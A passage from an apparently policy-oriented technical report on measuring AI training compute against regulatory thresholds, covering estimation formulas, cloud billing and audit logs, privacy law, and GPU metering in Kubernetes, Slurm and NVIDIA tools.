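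Restarts seem to matter less. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only 1%, which is less than two minutes of lost work per failure. At that failure rate, a developer that saved its weights less often and lost half an hour each time would waste about 17% of its accelerator-hours. Utilisation has to cover the same period as L. If L includes the stoppages, a utilisation figure that the developer measured while training ran smoothly will make the total too high.

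Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. At most, this adds a full forward pass, so the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. The Commission doesn't count the repeated work, so a reading from the chips' own counters could be up to a third above the legal figure even if both are correct.

A usage log should keep each input as well as the final number, because an unstated input can make a large difference. Heim and colleagues write that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, those chips would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough. They may have had a slower version of the H100 in mind, but they don't give the peak next to the estimate, so a reader can't tell.

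### From a capacity limit to training time

The hardware formula can also convert a limit on chip capacity into a limit on training. Suppose a rule allows a site no more than 12 million TPP. At about 15,800 TPP each, the site could hold about 760 H100s. (The 20,000 chips in the earlier example come to about 316 million TPP.)

For any mix of chips, dividing the total TPP by the bit length gives the peak in trillions of operations per second. Here, a TPP of 12 million divided by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the site achieves 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and would take 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

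Training at 8 bits would cut these times to about 193 days and just over five years without breaking the limit, because an H100's TPP is the same at 8 bits as at 16. At 60% utilisation as well, the site would reach 10²⁵ in about 129 days. To rule out a run of that size within a year, a regulator would need to set a much lower capacity limit or count accelerator-hours too.

### Upper bounds and best estimates

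The upper bound that a provider gets by assuming peak throughput is most useful for showing that a customer has not crossed a compute threshold. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes at least about 28 million H100-hours in 16-bit, or 14 million in 8-bit, so a provider can clear any customer that used fewer than 14 million without knowing anything about its work. For example, if a B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the 253,000 hours used for Soofi S come to at most about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit, or 4 × 10²⁴ in 8-bit. Deutsche Telekom, which operates the cloud, could have told from its own records that the run was below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

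Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which a provider makes from billing records and an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, which uses readings such as power, network traffic and the chips' counters. They treat both as upper bounds, because a provider can't be sure that all the operations went into one model. But a theoretical estimate that assumes 40% utilisation is too low if a single job fills the whole rental and achieves 55%. To guarantee an upper bound, the provider has to assume that the chips ran at their peak speed for the smallest number format the customer might be using. Even then, the bound covers only the hours that this provider sold. Chen and colleagues, for example, used several cloud companies and started from a model that had been trained elsewhere.

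An upper bound is a poor basis for saying that a customer has crossed a threshold. In the example, it would reach 10²⁶ when the model had used only 4 × 10²⁵. A best estimate is fairer for notifying a regulator or for any decision that puts duties on the developer, and the developer is usually the one who can make it. A provider's guess of 40% utilisation will often be too rough for this. If true utilisation can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the guess may be off by half, but the Commission's 30% margin allows only values between 28% and 52%.

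Chen and colleagues applied the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of their model's training. Their best estimate was 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 7.1 × 10²³ if the hardware had run at peak throughout. The best estimate implies an average utilisation of about 65%, slightly above the usual range. Assuming a flat 30% would have given less than half their estimate. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the result depends on utilisation, and it would make sense for providers to log both too.

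### Comparing the two methods

If the provider knows the accelerator-hours and the developer declares the parameters and tokens, anyone with both can calculate the utilisation that would make the two agree:

U = 6 × P × D ÷ (N × L × H)

In the example, the 70 million hours come to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full peak. If the developer declared a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33.3 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 40%, which is plausible. If it declared only 10 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 12%. Slow code, idle chips or many experiments could explain the lower figure, but so could a developer leaving out most of the training. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so if the result is higher, at least one input must be wrong. The developer may have entered total parameters instead of active ones, or the provider may have missed some of the chips.

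One of the Commission's examples, Model H, has 1 billion parameters and used 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the architecture method, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the highest token count given in the Commission's examples. Even with that highest count, 36 trillion, utilisation would have been about 16%. The Commission gives no token count for Model H, so the cause of the mismatch isn't certain. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or they spent much of their time on something other than updating this model, such as running a larger one for it to imitate.

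Erben and colleagues report that the two methods generally agree to within a factor of two. They suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance, and they accept that the comparison can't detect consistent false reporting. A threshold of ten times seems too generous, because few innocent errors are that large once someone has checked the number format and the active parameters. An implied utilisation below 20% or above 60% is a reasonable trigger for questions.

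The comparison also fails if both estimates rely on the same inputs. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the model's size and its tokens per second, which are also the inputs to the architecture method. If they put that utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak performance cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D again. The two estimates will then agree even if the parameter or token count is wrong. To check the estimate, the regulator needs accelerator-hours from the provider or a utilisation figure from some other measurement.

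For the final figure, Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that falls closer to the smaller one. This works for honest errors but is risky if the developer wants a low number. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer reports this correctly under the hardware method but reports 5 × 10²⁴ under the architecture method. The estimates differ by a factor of four, well short of ten, and their harmonic mean is 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. A regulator would do better to use the higher estimate until the developer has explained the difference.

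## Recording use in the cloud provider's systems

A compute provider counts accelerator-hours from records it already keeps to allocate machines and send bills. These records show which machines a customer held and for how long, but little about what the machines did.

### From reservation to bill

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s on 125 AWS servers for 30 days. It would probably reserve them in advance, since that many may not be available on the day. AWS's reservation record lists the owner's account, the machine type, the location, the start and end dates, and the total and remaining number of machines. The machine type determines the number of accelerators in each machine and their peak FLOP/s, so before the developer runs anything, AWS can calculate the most compute the reservation could deliver.

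When the developer starts a machine, the control plane adds an event to an audit log, which AWS calls CloudTrail. The sample event in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes the account, user, time and service. The control plane logs another event when the developer deletes the machine, and the time between the two events is how long the developer held it. These logs cover changes to machines but not the programs that run on them. On Azure, Microsoft also logs creations, updates and deletions by default, but the customer has to turn on more detailed logs for each resource.

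Billing records show this use in hours. The export in AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* has up to 125 columns, and a line can cover one machine for one hour. In November 2025, AWS began to label reserved capacity as reserved, used or unused, including capacity that customers reserve specifically for machine learning (AWS, 2025). If the developer in the example starts its machines five days late, its records for the month will show 720,000 accelerator-hours reserved and 600,000 used.

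The customer chooses how much detail its copy of the usage report contains. It can ask for monthly entries instead of hourly ones, or for totals that combine machines. A regulator that asks a developer for this report should therefore specify hourly entries for each machine, or get the data from the provider.

Bills for managed services can be more informative than bills for rented servers. According to AWS (2026), billing lines for Bedrock, its service for using ready-made models, have named the operation since January 2026, such as "InvokeModelInference", instead of using the generic label "Usage". On a rented server, the customer runs the model, so AWS has no such operation to list.

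Providers also meter network traffic and energy. Heim and colleagues write that providers measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. The layout of the network shows which machines could work together on one job, and the traffic between them suggests which ones do. This matters because legal thresholds usually apply to a model, not a customer, and 125 servers that never exchange data are probably not training one model. Energy use is a rough check on whether the machines were working. A busy server draws much more power than an idle one, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of arithmetic done.

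### How soon the records arrive and how long they last

CloudTrail delivers log files about five minutes after an event on average, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. Microsoft gives 3 to 20 minutes for Azure. Billing data is slower. Vantage, which sells software for managing cloud costs, says a customer's first AWS report can take up to 24 hours, later ones arrive daily, and the figures become final only at the end of the month.

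A day's delay hardly matters for a report to a regulator, but it matters for a cap because 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP in a day. That is 7% of the EU's threshold and 68% of the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in the strictest proposed ban. In 20 minutes, they perform only about 10²² FLOP. A provider that enforces a cap should therefore count use from its allocation records and correct the total afterwards from the bill.

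The standard audit logs on AWS and Azure can expire before a long training run ends. AWS keeps its event history for 90 days, according to *Working with CloudTrail event history*, and Microsoft deletes Azure's entries after the same period. Google Cloud keeps its logs of administrators' actions and system events for 400 days, and customers can't change that. The earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run took 146 days on 20,000 chips, so its launch events would disappear from the standard AWS and Azure logs eight weeks before it ended.

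An AWS customer can keep a copy of its log indefinitely, but in storage that the customer controls. These retention periods apply to the logs that customers can see. Providers may well keep their own records for longer. Heim and colleagues found that providers generally keep them for as long as the law or their business requires.

### The provider as an intermediary

Heim and colleagues propose using compute providers as intermediaries and compare this to aviation, where airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. Banks have similar duties under money-laundering law.

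Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects customers' models and data from theft. Large providers can stop most opportunistic attackers, but probably not a government's hackers. As a record keeper, it retains data on who used how much compute, so that a government can follow the growth of AI and trace who was responsible after an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and compares what they declare with its own data. As an enforcer, it withholds machines from customers who break the rules. A provider can easily close an account, but it can't shut down a particular model without seeing the customer's code.

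Record keeping requires the least new work. Verification is more demanding, since the provider has to analyse what its customers are doing, and it also raises harder legal questions. How much a provider could verify depends on the data. Apart from customers' names and payment details, Heim and colleagues divide it into four levels:

| Level | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Main weakness |
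|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Doesn't reveal what the machines did |
| Cluster | Power, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service running | A customer can change the pattern, at some cost in efficiency |
| Node (a single server) | Activity of accelerator cores, memory traffic | Some do | A customer can change the pattern, at some cost in efficiency |
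| Workload | Code, data, hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step) | No, by design | Exposes trade secrets and private data |

Records at the billing level are the hardest for a customer to falsify, because even a customer who gives a false name can hardly change the number of hours on the provider's bill. Billing data is also enough to calculate the upper bounds in the previous section.

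Heim and colleagues based these findings on providers' privacy policies and on conversations with the companies, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. The sample is small and nearly three years old, and AWS's newer labels for unused capacity suggest that billing data has become more informative since then. More seriously, no major provider had published exactly how it allocates, measures and bills for use, so outsiders have to trust the hours that providers report.

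### A minimal log entry

None of the existing records is quite enough for a compute estimate. A reservation doesn't show use, an audit event doesn't show how fast the chips are, and a billing line may not identify who was behind the account. A provider could combine them into one entry per customer, cluster and hour:

| Field | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and version | 4127, version 1 | Allows corrections without losing the original |
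| Legal entity, account using the machines, account paying | Example Labs, account A, account B | The user and the payer can differ |
| End customer, if someone resells the machines | None | The direct customer may not be the developer |
| Hour, in UTC | 6 November 2026, 14:00–15:00 | Gives the rate of use as well as the total |
| Site and cluster | Site 2, cluster 3 | Shows which machines could share a job |
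| Accelerator type and number | 1,000 H100s | Gives the peak FLOP/s |
| Accelerator-hours reserved and running | 1,000 and 1,000 | Separates unused capacity |
| Energy | 950 kWh | Helps to detect idle machines |
| Data exchanged inside the cluster and with the outside | 9,000 TB and 0.4 TB | Suggests whether the machines worked together |
| Customer's declaration | Run A, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | Allows a best estimate |

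The entry needs its own number because a billing line's identifier isn't consistent between reports, according to AWS's *Identity columns*. It also needs to name a legal entity because accounts are unreliable units for recording use. AWS's *CapacityReservationBillingRequest* describes how a reservation's owner can request that another account pay for the unused part. An account can also move between organisations mid-month, and a new export for that month then omits the account's use before the move.

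The example developer's entries for the month add up to 600,000 running accelerator-hours. At peak throughput, that is at most 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit or 4.3 × 10²⁴ in 8-bit, so the developer can't have reached the EU threshold on these machines alone. The declared utilization of 40% gives a best estimate of 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The declaration has a separate field so that a false one doesn't affect the upper bound. Hourly entries also show how fast the customer is using compute. Heim and colleagues consider this rate as important as the total because a developer may carry out only part of a run with each provider.

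Providers could probably adapt FOCUS, an open standard for cloud bills. It already has a field for whether a charge covers used or unused reserved capacity, as the FinOps Foundation's *Capacity Reservation Status* explains, and AWS offers exports in this format. Providers would still have to add fields for energy, traffic and the customer's declaration.

The provider should hold the original entries, because it makes the measurements and the customer has an interest in understating its use. The customer should get a copy so that it can dispute mistakes. A regulator could receive a notice when a customer's total approaches a threshold and request the underlying entries if something looks wrong, so it doesn't need a continuous feed. Heim and colleagues also suggest giving regulators high-level figures on request and keeping the details confidential unless an investigation needs them. Someone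 other than the provider should hold a cryptographic hash of the log so that later changes can be detected.

Heim and colleagues don't say how many years the records should last. The European Commission's tracking period is the whole life of the model, so even Google's 400-day retention period is too short. Keeping the hourly entries for five years seems reasonable, and the storage cost would be trivial, since one customer's cluster produces only 8,760 a year. Detailed readings of power and traffic can reveal much more about a customer's methods, so the provider could delete them after about 90 days unless an investigation is under way.

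### Idle chips, resale, leased buildings and private clusters

AWS's "unused" label means that a customer reserved capacity and didn't run a machine on it. A machine can also run for days while its accelerators do nothing, and those hours will appear on the bill as used. Energy readings can reveal the larger gaps between billed and actual use. The estimate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s comes to about 1 kilowatt per chip, so the developer's 600,000 running hours should take about 600 megawatt-hours. If the meter shows 250 megawatt-hours, the chips were probably idle or lightly loaded for much of the month. Converting that shortfall directly into a lower FLOP figure would be risky, because power and arithmetic aren't proportional. Measuring the arithmetic more accurately requires readings from inside the server.

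If a company rents machines from a provider and resells access to them, the provider's log names the reseller rather than the actual user. Ten small unrelated jobs may then look like one large one, or one developer's use may be spread across several resellers' accounts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that covered resale as part of know-your-customer checks for foreign users. Tim Fist explains in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that American providers would have had to make their foreign resellers identify customers and report large training runs. The AI part of the rule depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. A reseller's log should cite the provider's entry numbers so that a regulator who combines the two logs doesn't count the same hours twice.

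A long lease can leave even less of a record. A developer that rents servers for a year may generate one event when the lease starts and another when it ends, which is a good reason to write entries every hour, even when nothing changes. If the developer leases a whole building and installs its own chips, the landlord supplies only space, power and cooling, and has no control plane to consult. A steady 20 megawatts would suggest about 20,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. But newer chips do more arithmetic with the same energy, so the landlord can't get a reliable upper bound on compute from the power bill without knowing which chips are installed.

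Heim and colleagues note that EU rules already require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. That capacity could power roughly 500 H100s. Annual figures can't isolate a training run, but they could reveal a site that uses far more power than its declared chips would need.

A developer that uses its own cluster may not receive a bill. It can produce the same hourly entries from its scheduling software, but it would be recording its own compliance. Heim and colleagues insist that a technology company shouldn't escape the rules by classifying its use as internal. They suggest that owners declare the location and total capacity of large clusters, that governments make spot checks, and that a registry track sales and transfers of advanced chips. A registry would at least give an upper bound on a company's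 training compute, though a loose one if the company uses most of its chips to serve customers.

### Privacy and constitutional objections

Such a log could expose trade secrets or help a government monitor its citizens. Reports under the 2024 proposal were to include the compute used, the expected dates of the run, the security of the weights and information on training practices. Fist doubts that a French AI company would want its American cloud provider to track what kinds of models it was developing, since the provider is often a direct competitor.

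In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Lu examines whether such rules would violate the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches. It doesn't normally apply to private companies, but a company that searches mainly on the government's behalf can become its agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report any images it found but not to search for them. By the same reasoning, a rule that makes providers report training runs they already know about is less likely to violate the amendment than one that makes them inspect their customers' data.

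Another question is whether customers can reasonably expect the information to stay private. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that phone customers can't expect this for the numbers they dial, which the phone company records for its own business. Callers do have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they say. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs and compute purchases like dialled numbers, and encrypted training data like the contents of calls. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a constitutional right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language. Lu replies that modern encryption works more like a lock, and that the Supreme Court has since given more weight to the scale and sensitivity of digital data.

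But *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), one of the cases Lu relies on, also complicates the argument about logs. In that case, the Court protected mobile phones' location records, even though phone companies held them and they contained no conversations. Hourly totals of accelerator-hours reveal much less than a person's movements, so Lu is probably right about them. The argument is less clearly right about second-by-second readings of power and network traffic, because they might reveal how a developer builds its models.

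Providers could raise a separate objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually allow compulsory business disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks the time and size of a training run would qualify, but that a provider's judgement of whether a model could help malicious hackers might not. The 2024 proposal was vulnerable to this objection because it covered models according to their capabilities and didn't explain how a provider would assess those capabilities.

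Lu goes further and argues that forcing a provider to write software to decrypt customers' data would be unconstitutional. This seems much less certain. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted its help unlocking a phone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means and the courts never settled the matter.

The main reply to these objections is that a regulator often needs only coarse data. Fist notes, for example, that a customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is probably not hosting a blog. Chip type, quantity and hours are enough to rule out nearly all of a provider's customers and identify the few who need a closer look. Lu also recommends limiting the rules to objective measures of use, but accepts that regulators would learn less about the actual risk. Fist expects regulators to need more detail to avoid false alarms and missed cases. They could request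 it for individual customers through a legal process, without making providers collect it from everyone.

Coarse data can still be commercially sensitive. If a developer's reservation grows from 5,000 chips to 50,000, a rival can guess that a new model is coming. The provider has to know the reservation's size to supply the machines, but its own AI researchers don't, so it should restrict who can read the log.

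Reporting across borders is harder. Heim and colleagues point out that EU data-protection law mostly covers individuals and places fewer limits on data about companies. But the European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the US. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

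## Metering accelerators inside hosts and containers

Billing records don't show which of a customer's jobs used an accelerator or how much arithmetic it did. Software on the server can record both by tracking which container is assigned each chip and reading the chip's counters. These readings let an operator measure utilisation instead of assuming it. On many rented machines, though, the tenant runs that software.

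### How a container gets an accelerator

Take a server with eight GPUs in a Kubernetes cluster, and a training job whose container needs two of them. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and an agent on each server, the kubelet, launches them. The kubelet can't set up a GPU by itself. For that it relies on a device plugin, a small program that usually comes from the chip's maker. Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* describes the process:

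1. The plugin registers with the kubelet and lists the chips on the server, including which of them are healthy.
2. The kubelet reports to the cluster's control plane that the server has eight GPUs.
3. The user submits a pod that requests two GPUs, and the scheduler places it on a server with at least two free.
4. The kubelet sends the plugin an allocation request for two particular chips, and the plugin returns the device files and settings that the container needs.
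5. The container runtime, the program that creates containers, starts the container with access to those two chips.

Under this system, a container gets whole chips that no other container can hold at the same time, which makes charging simple. If a pod with two chips runs for ten hours, its owner has used 20 accelerator-hours.

The kubelet also lists the chips that each container holds, and monitoring software with administrator rights can read this list. It covers only running pods, so an operator who wants a history has to save the start and end times of each allocation somewhere else. When a chip fails, Kubernetes stops offering it to new pods but leaves it allocated to the pod that already has it, so a total of allocated hours can include time after the failure.

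Kubernetes (2025) announced that a newer system, Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), became generally available in version 1.34. A pod refers to a claim that describes the device it needs, instead of asking for a number of chips. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* explains that the chip's driver publishes a list of devices and their properties, and the scheduler finds one that fits and writes the device's name into the claim. When several claims share a device, the scheduler also records how much of the device's capacity each claim reserved.

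A claim is therefore a ready-made record of who was given what, but it doesn't fully measure use. Up to 256 pods can share one claim, and the claim shows that they all had access to the chip but not which of them did the work. It also records the capacity reserved, not the capacity used. When Kubernetes generates a claim for a single pod, it deletes the claim once the pod ends, so the operator has to copy the details out before then. Administrators can also request access for maintenance to chips that other pods are already using. A log should mark those requests so that the administrator's work isn't counted as the pod owner's.

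Many clusters will probably run both systems for some time. DRA drivers can also serve old-style requests for a number of GPUs without changes to the request, so one server may use a device plugin while another uses DRA. This feature became stable in version 1.37, according to Kubernetes (2026). The kubelet's list is better for reading allocations than either system's own records because it covers both.

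### What control groups count

Linux attributes resource use to containers through a general mechanism called control groups, or cgroups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation, describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one. A new process starts in the same group as the process that created it, and a limit on a group applies to everything below it in the tree. A container's processes normally share a group, so the kernel can total their processor time and memory even if the program starts hundreds of helper processes.

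This scheme works poorly for accelerators. A program reaches a GPU through a device file, and the kernel can allow or deny each attempt to open that file based on the rules for the program's group. This check doesn't record how long the GPU then works for the program.

The kernel can also count the accelerator memory that a group holds, using the dmem controller that Lankhorst added in *kernel/cgroup*. The controller records current and peak use in bytes and can set a maximum. It entered Linux in January 2025, according to *History log of /linux/Documentation/core-api/cgroup.rst*. It works only if the chip's driver registers its memory with the kernel, and Heo's example uses an Intel driver. Memory use is also a poor guide to how much arithmetic a chip does, because an idle chatbot can fill as much of its memory as a training job running at full speed.

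Heo lists no controller for accelerator time or FLOP. Kernel developers can add other resources to the "miscellaneous" controller, but it counts resources that a group holds and later releases. FLOP are never released, so a cumulative total would need a different kind of counter.

Control groups still help identify who is using a chip. NVIDIA's driver can list the processes using it, and Linux shows each process's control group, which the operator can use to find the container and its owner. The operator has to look this up while the process is running, because Linux reuses process IDs.

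### Busy time and tensor activity

NVIDIA provides two main sources of readings. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) reports basic readings such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) adds more detailed counters of activity in different parts of the chip.

The best-known reading is "GPU utilisation". NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* defines it as the percentage of a period, between a sixth of a second and a second long, in which at least one kernel was running on the GPU. (A kernel here is a small program that runs on the GPU, not the core of the operating system.) The kernel's size doesn't affect the reading, so a kernel that keeps only one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors (the units that hold its cores) occupied gives a reading of 100%.

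The *DCGM Metrics Reference* from the Kempner Institute warns that the "GPU utilisation" reading can also stay high while a program is stalled. Most of EngGPT2's pre-training achieved 21% of its chips' peak FLOP/s. If a job at that level kept its chips busy all the time, treating "GPU utilisation" as the share of peak FLOP/s achieved would overstate its compute almost fivefold.

NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines several counters that get closer to the arithmetic:

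| Counter | What it measures | Main limitation for counting FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Time in which any kernel was running | Ignores how much of the chip the kernel used |
| Multiprocessor (SM) activity | Time in which each multiprocessor had work, averaged over all of them | Includes work that is waiting for data |
| Tensor activity | Clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were active | Depends on clock speed and number format |
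| Memory activity | Clock cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory | Measures data, not arithmetic |
| NVLink traffic | Bytes sent to and received from other accelerators over NVIDIA's fast links | Measures communication, not arithmetic |

Tensor activity is the best of these for estimating FLOP, because training is mostly matrix multiplication, but the operator has to adjust it for clock speed:

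F ≈ A × (f ÷ f_max) × H × t

F is the number of operations in an interval of t seconds, A is average tensor activity, H is the chip's peak FLOP/s in the number format used, and f ÷ f_max is its actual clock speed divided by the clock speed at which the maker quotes that peak. For an H100 with 45% tensor activity running at 90% of that clock speed, one hour of 16-bit work comes to about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 40.5% utilisation.

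Multiplying tensor activity by a chip's peak speed can overestimate how fast it actually ran. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a test program that did only 16-bit matrix multiplication on an A100 reached about 253 trillion operations per second, with tensor activity of about 93%. The A100's peak is 312 trillion, so multiplying activity by peak gives 290 trillion, which is 15% too high. NVIDIA doesn't discuss the difference, but a slower clock may explain it, because the counter measures a share of clock cycles and chips under heavy load often slow their clocks to stay within their power limit.

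The number format can cause a larger error, since 8-bit arithmetic typically runs at twice the 16-bit rate. The Kempner Institute at Harvard lists separate tensor counters for several formats, including 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating point. An operator who logs only the combined counter has to ask the developer which format it used, or assume the fastest one.

Tensor readings can also give a regulator the independent utilisation figure needed to compare the hardware and architecture methods. However, the readings include repeated calculations and failed experiments, which the law may exclude.

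### From counters to containers

A chip's counters contain no customer names. On Kubernetes, a program called DCGM Exporter runs on every server, reads the counters, and queries the kubelet to find out which pod has each chip, as a user explains in *Is the Pod Resources API disabled on Rancher Kubernetes Engine?*. It then adds the names of the container, pod and namespace (a division of the cluster, often one per team) to each reading and publishes it. The kubelet used to report NVIDIA readings itself, but Kubernetes (2020) deprecated this in favour of agents from the chip makers.

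The labels are sometimes missing. The same user found that the exporter returned no information about other pods on two Kubernetes services. In *Dcgm-exporter in gke doesnot gives pods,namespace,container names in metrics of mig*, another user posted readings from a partitioned A100 on Google's service with blank container, namespace and pod labels. These are individual complaints and may reflect old versions or local settings. Even so, an operator should compare labelled readings with total chip activity, because a report that adds up use by customer will silently omit unlabelled use.

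NVIDIA's driver can also keep statistics for each process, which remain readable after the process ends, according to NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics*. NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_t* shows that "utilisation" in these statistics is again busy time, so a figure of 60% for a ten-hour process means that some kernel was running for six hours. A newer version, described in NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_v2_t Struct Reference* (May 2026), adds a running sum of utilisation and the number of samples in that sum.

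The driver keeps these statistics in a fixed-size buffer, so new entries eventually overwrite old ones. The feature also turns off whenever the driver unloads, according to Ubuntu's copy of an older NVIDIA manual. An operator should therefore save each process's entry as soon as the process ends. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* lists a more serious limit for shared chips, which is that the statistics support only one process per GPU at a time.

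### Charging jobs in Slurm

Slurm, which is common on research clusters, records use by job rather than by container, and can use control groups to restrict each job to its assigned chips. If the administrator has set up accounting, a database stores each job's user, project account, start and end times, and allocated resources. A job that holds 16 GPUs for ten hours counts as 160 accelerator-hours, whether or not it uses containers.

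That total can be wrong for two reasons. First, GPUs are not among the "trackable resources" that Slurm counts by default. Until an administrator adds them, the database may show how many processors and servers a job held but not how many accelerators. Second, a job that Slurm requeues and restarts keeps its number, and the standard report may show only the latest attempt. A total based on that report would then omit the hours before the restart, although the chips were allocated during those hours.

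Slurm can also use NVML to store each job's GPU busy time and memory use, which makes it easy to find jobs that hold chips without using them. To estimate FLOP, the operator would do better to match the job's start and end times with tensor readings from DCGM.

### When several users share a chip

A large training run normally uses whole servers, so every reading from a chip belongs to one job. Smaller jobs often can't use all of a modern accelerator's capacity, so operators run several on one chip to avoid wasting it.

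Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a chip in hardware into as many as seven instances, each with its own memory and multiprocessors. DCGM reads each instance separately, and by default the exporter reports all of them, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*. In NVIDIA's example, two instances of an A100 had 42 multiprocessors each, out of the 98 that are available when the chip is divided. Both instances were about 98.6% active, while the reading for the whole chip was 84.5%:

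(2 × 42 ÷ 98) × 98.6% ≈ 84.5%

The chip-level figure is lower because 14 multiprocessors belonged to neither instance. An operator who bills each user for three sevenths of the chip recovers six sevenths of its cost and has to decide who pays for the rest. Estimating an instance's FLOP also requires scaling the chip's peak down to the instance's share of multiprocessors. An instance with 42 of the A100's 108 multiprocessors has a 16-bit peak of about 121 trillion operations per second. At 95% tensor activity, the estimate is about 115 trillion, while the test program measured 108 trillion on each instance.

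The way a chip is divided can change while the cluster is running, so the log needs to record the size of each instance and when it existed. Kubernetes (2026) reports that DRA support for dividing a chip on demand reached beta in version 1.36.

Time-slicing lets containers take turns using an undivided chip, as Kubernetes SIGs' *Time-slicing* explains. The counters still cover the whole chip. In *DCGM-Exporter*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported identical readings for every pod sharing a GPU this way. DCGM doesn't support that user's GPU, so the case is weak evidence about supported chips. But an operator who added up identical readings from four such pods would count the same work four times.

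Multi-Process Service (MPS) makes attribution even harder because it lets kernels from several processes run on a chip at the same time, so several users may be sharing the chip at any moment. NVIDIA's process statistics don't separate their work, because they count the shared MPS server as a single process.

| How users get the chip | Separate activity readings for each user | How reliably an operator can attribute use |
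|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | Yes | High, if the allocation record is complete |
| MIG | Yes | High, if the log includes the size of each instance |
| Time-slicing | No, only for the whole chip | Hours of access are clear, but arithmetic needs an assumption |
| MPS | No, only for the whole chip | Low, because users' work overlaps |

Dividing a shared chip's bill and dividing its compute can also require different methods. Suppose two containers time-slice an H100 for ten hours at $2 per hour. Container A trains a small model, and its kernels run for six hours at 45% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Container B answers occasional questions, and its kernels run for three hours at 5% of peak. The chip is idle for the remaining hour. The operator can divide the bill equally, since both containers had the same access, or in proportion to busy time. The table applies the same shares to the chip's total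 of about 1.01 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and compares the results with the work each container did.

| Method | A's bill | B's bill | A's compute | B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10.00 | $10.00 | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Busy time | $13.33 | $6.67 | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Actual arithmetic | – | – | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Both methods are defensible for billing but badly wrong as measures of training compute. Equal shares charge B for capacity it could have used, while busy time charges it for the turns it took. Busy time credits A with about 70% of its true total and B with more than six times the compute it did. Reusing a cost report as a compute log will understate the training job in a case like this, because training usually uses the accelerator more intensively.

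If the operator only needs to show that nobody has crossed a threshold, it can assign the chip's entire total to each container sharing it. This makes the sum too high but never undercounts a container. If the operator needs a best estimate, it would be simpler to run training jobs on whole chips or MIG instances and use time-slicing and MPS only for work whose FLOP nobody needs to count.

### What measurement costs

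Basic monitoring adds almost no overhead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine NVML values once a second on nine models of NVIDIA GPU and report that this did not measurably slow the programs running on them. The values were GPU and memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the connection to the server's main processor. They used the readings to build a classifier that detects training. None of the nine values measures tensor activity, so they are better for telling whether a chip is working than for counting its operations.

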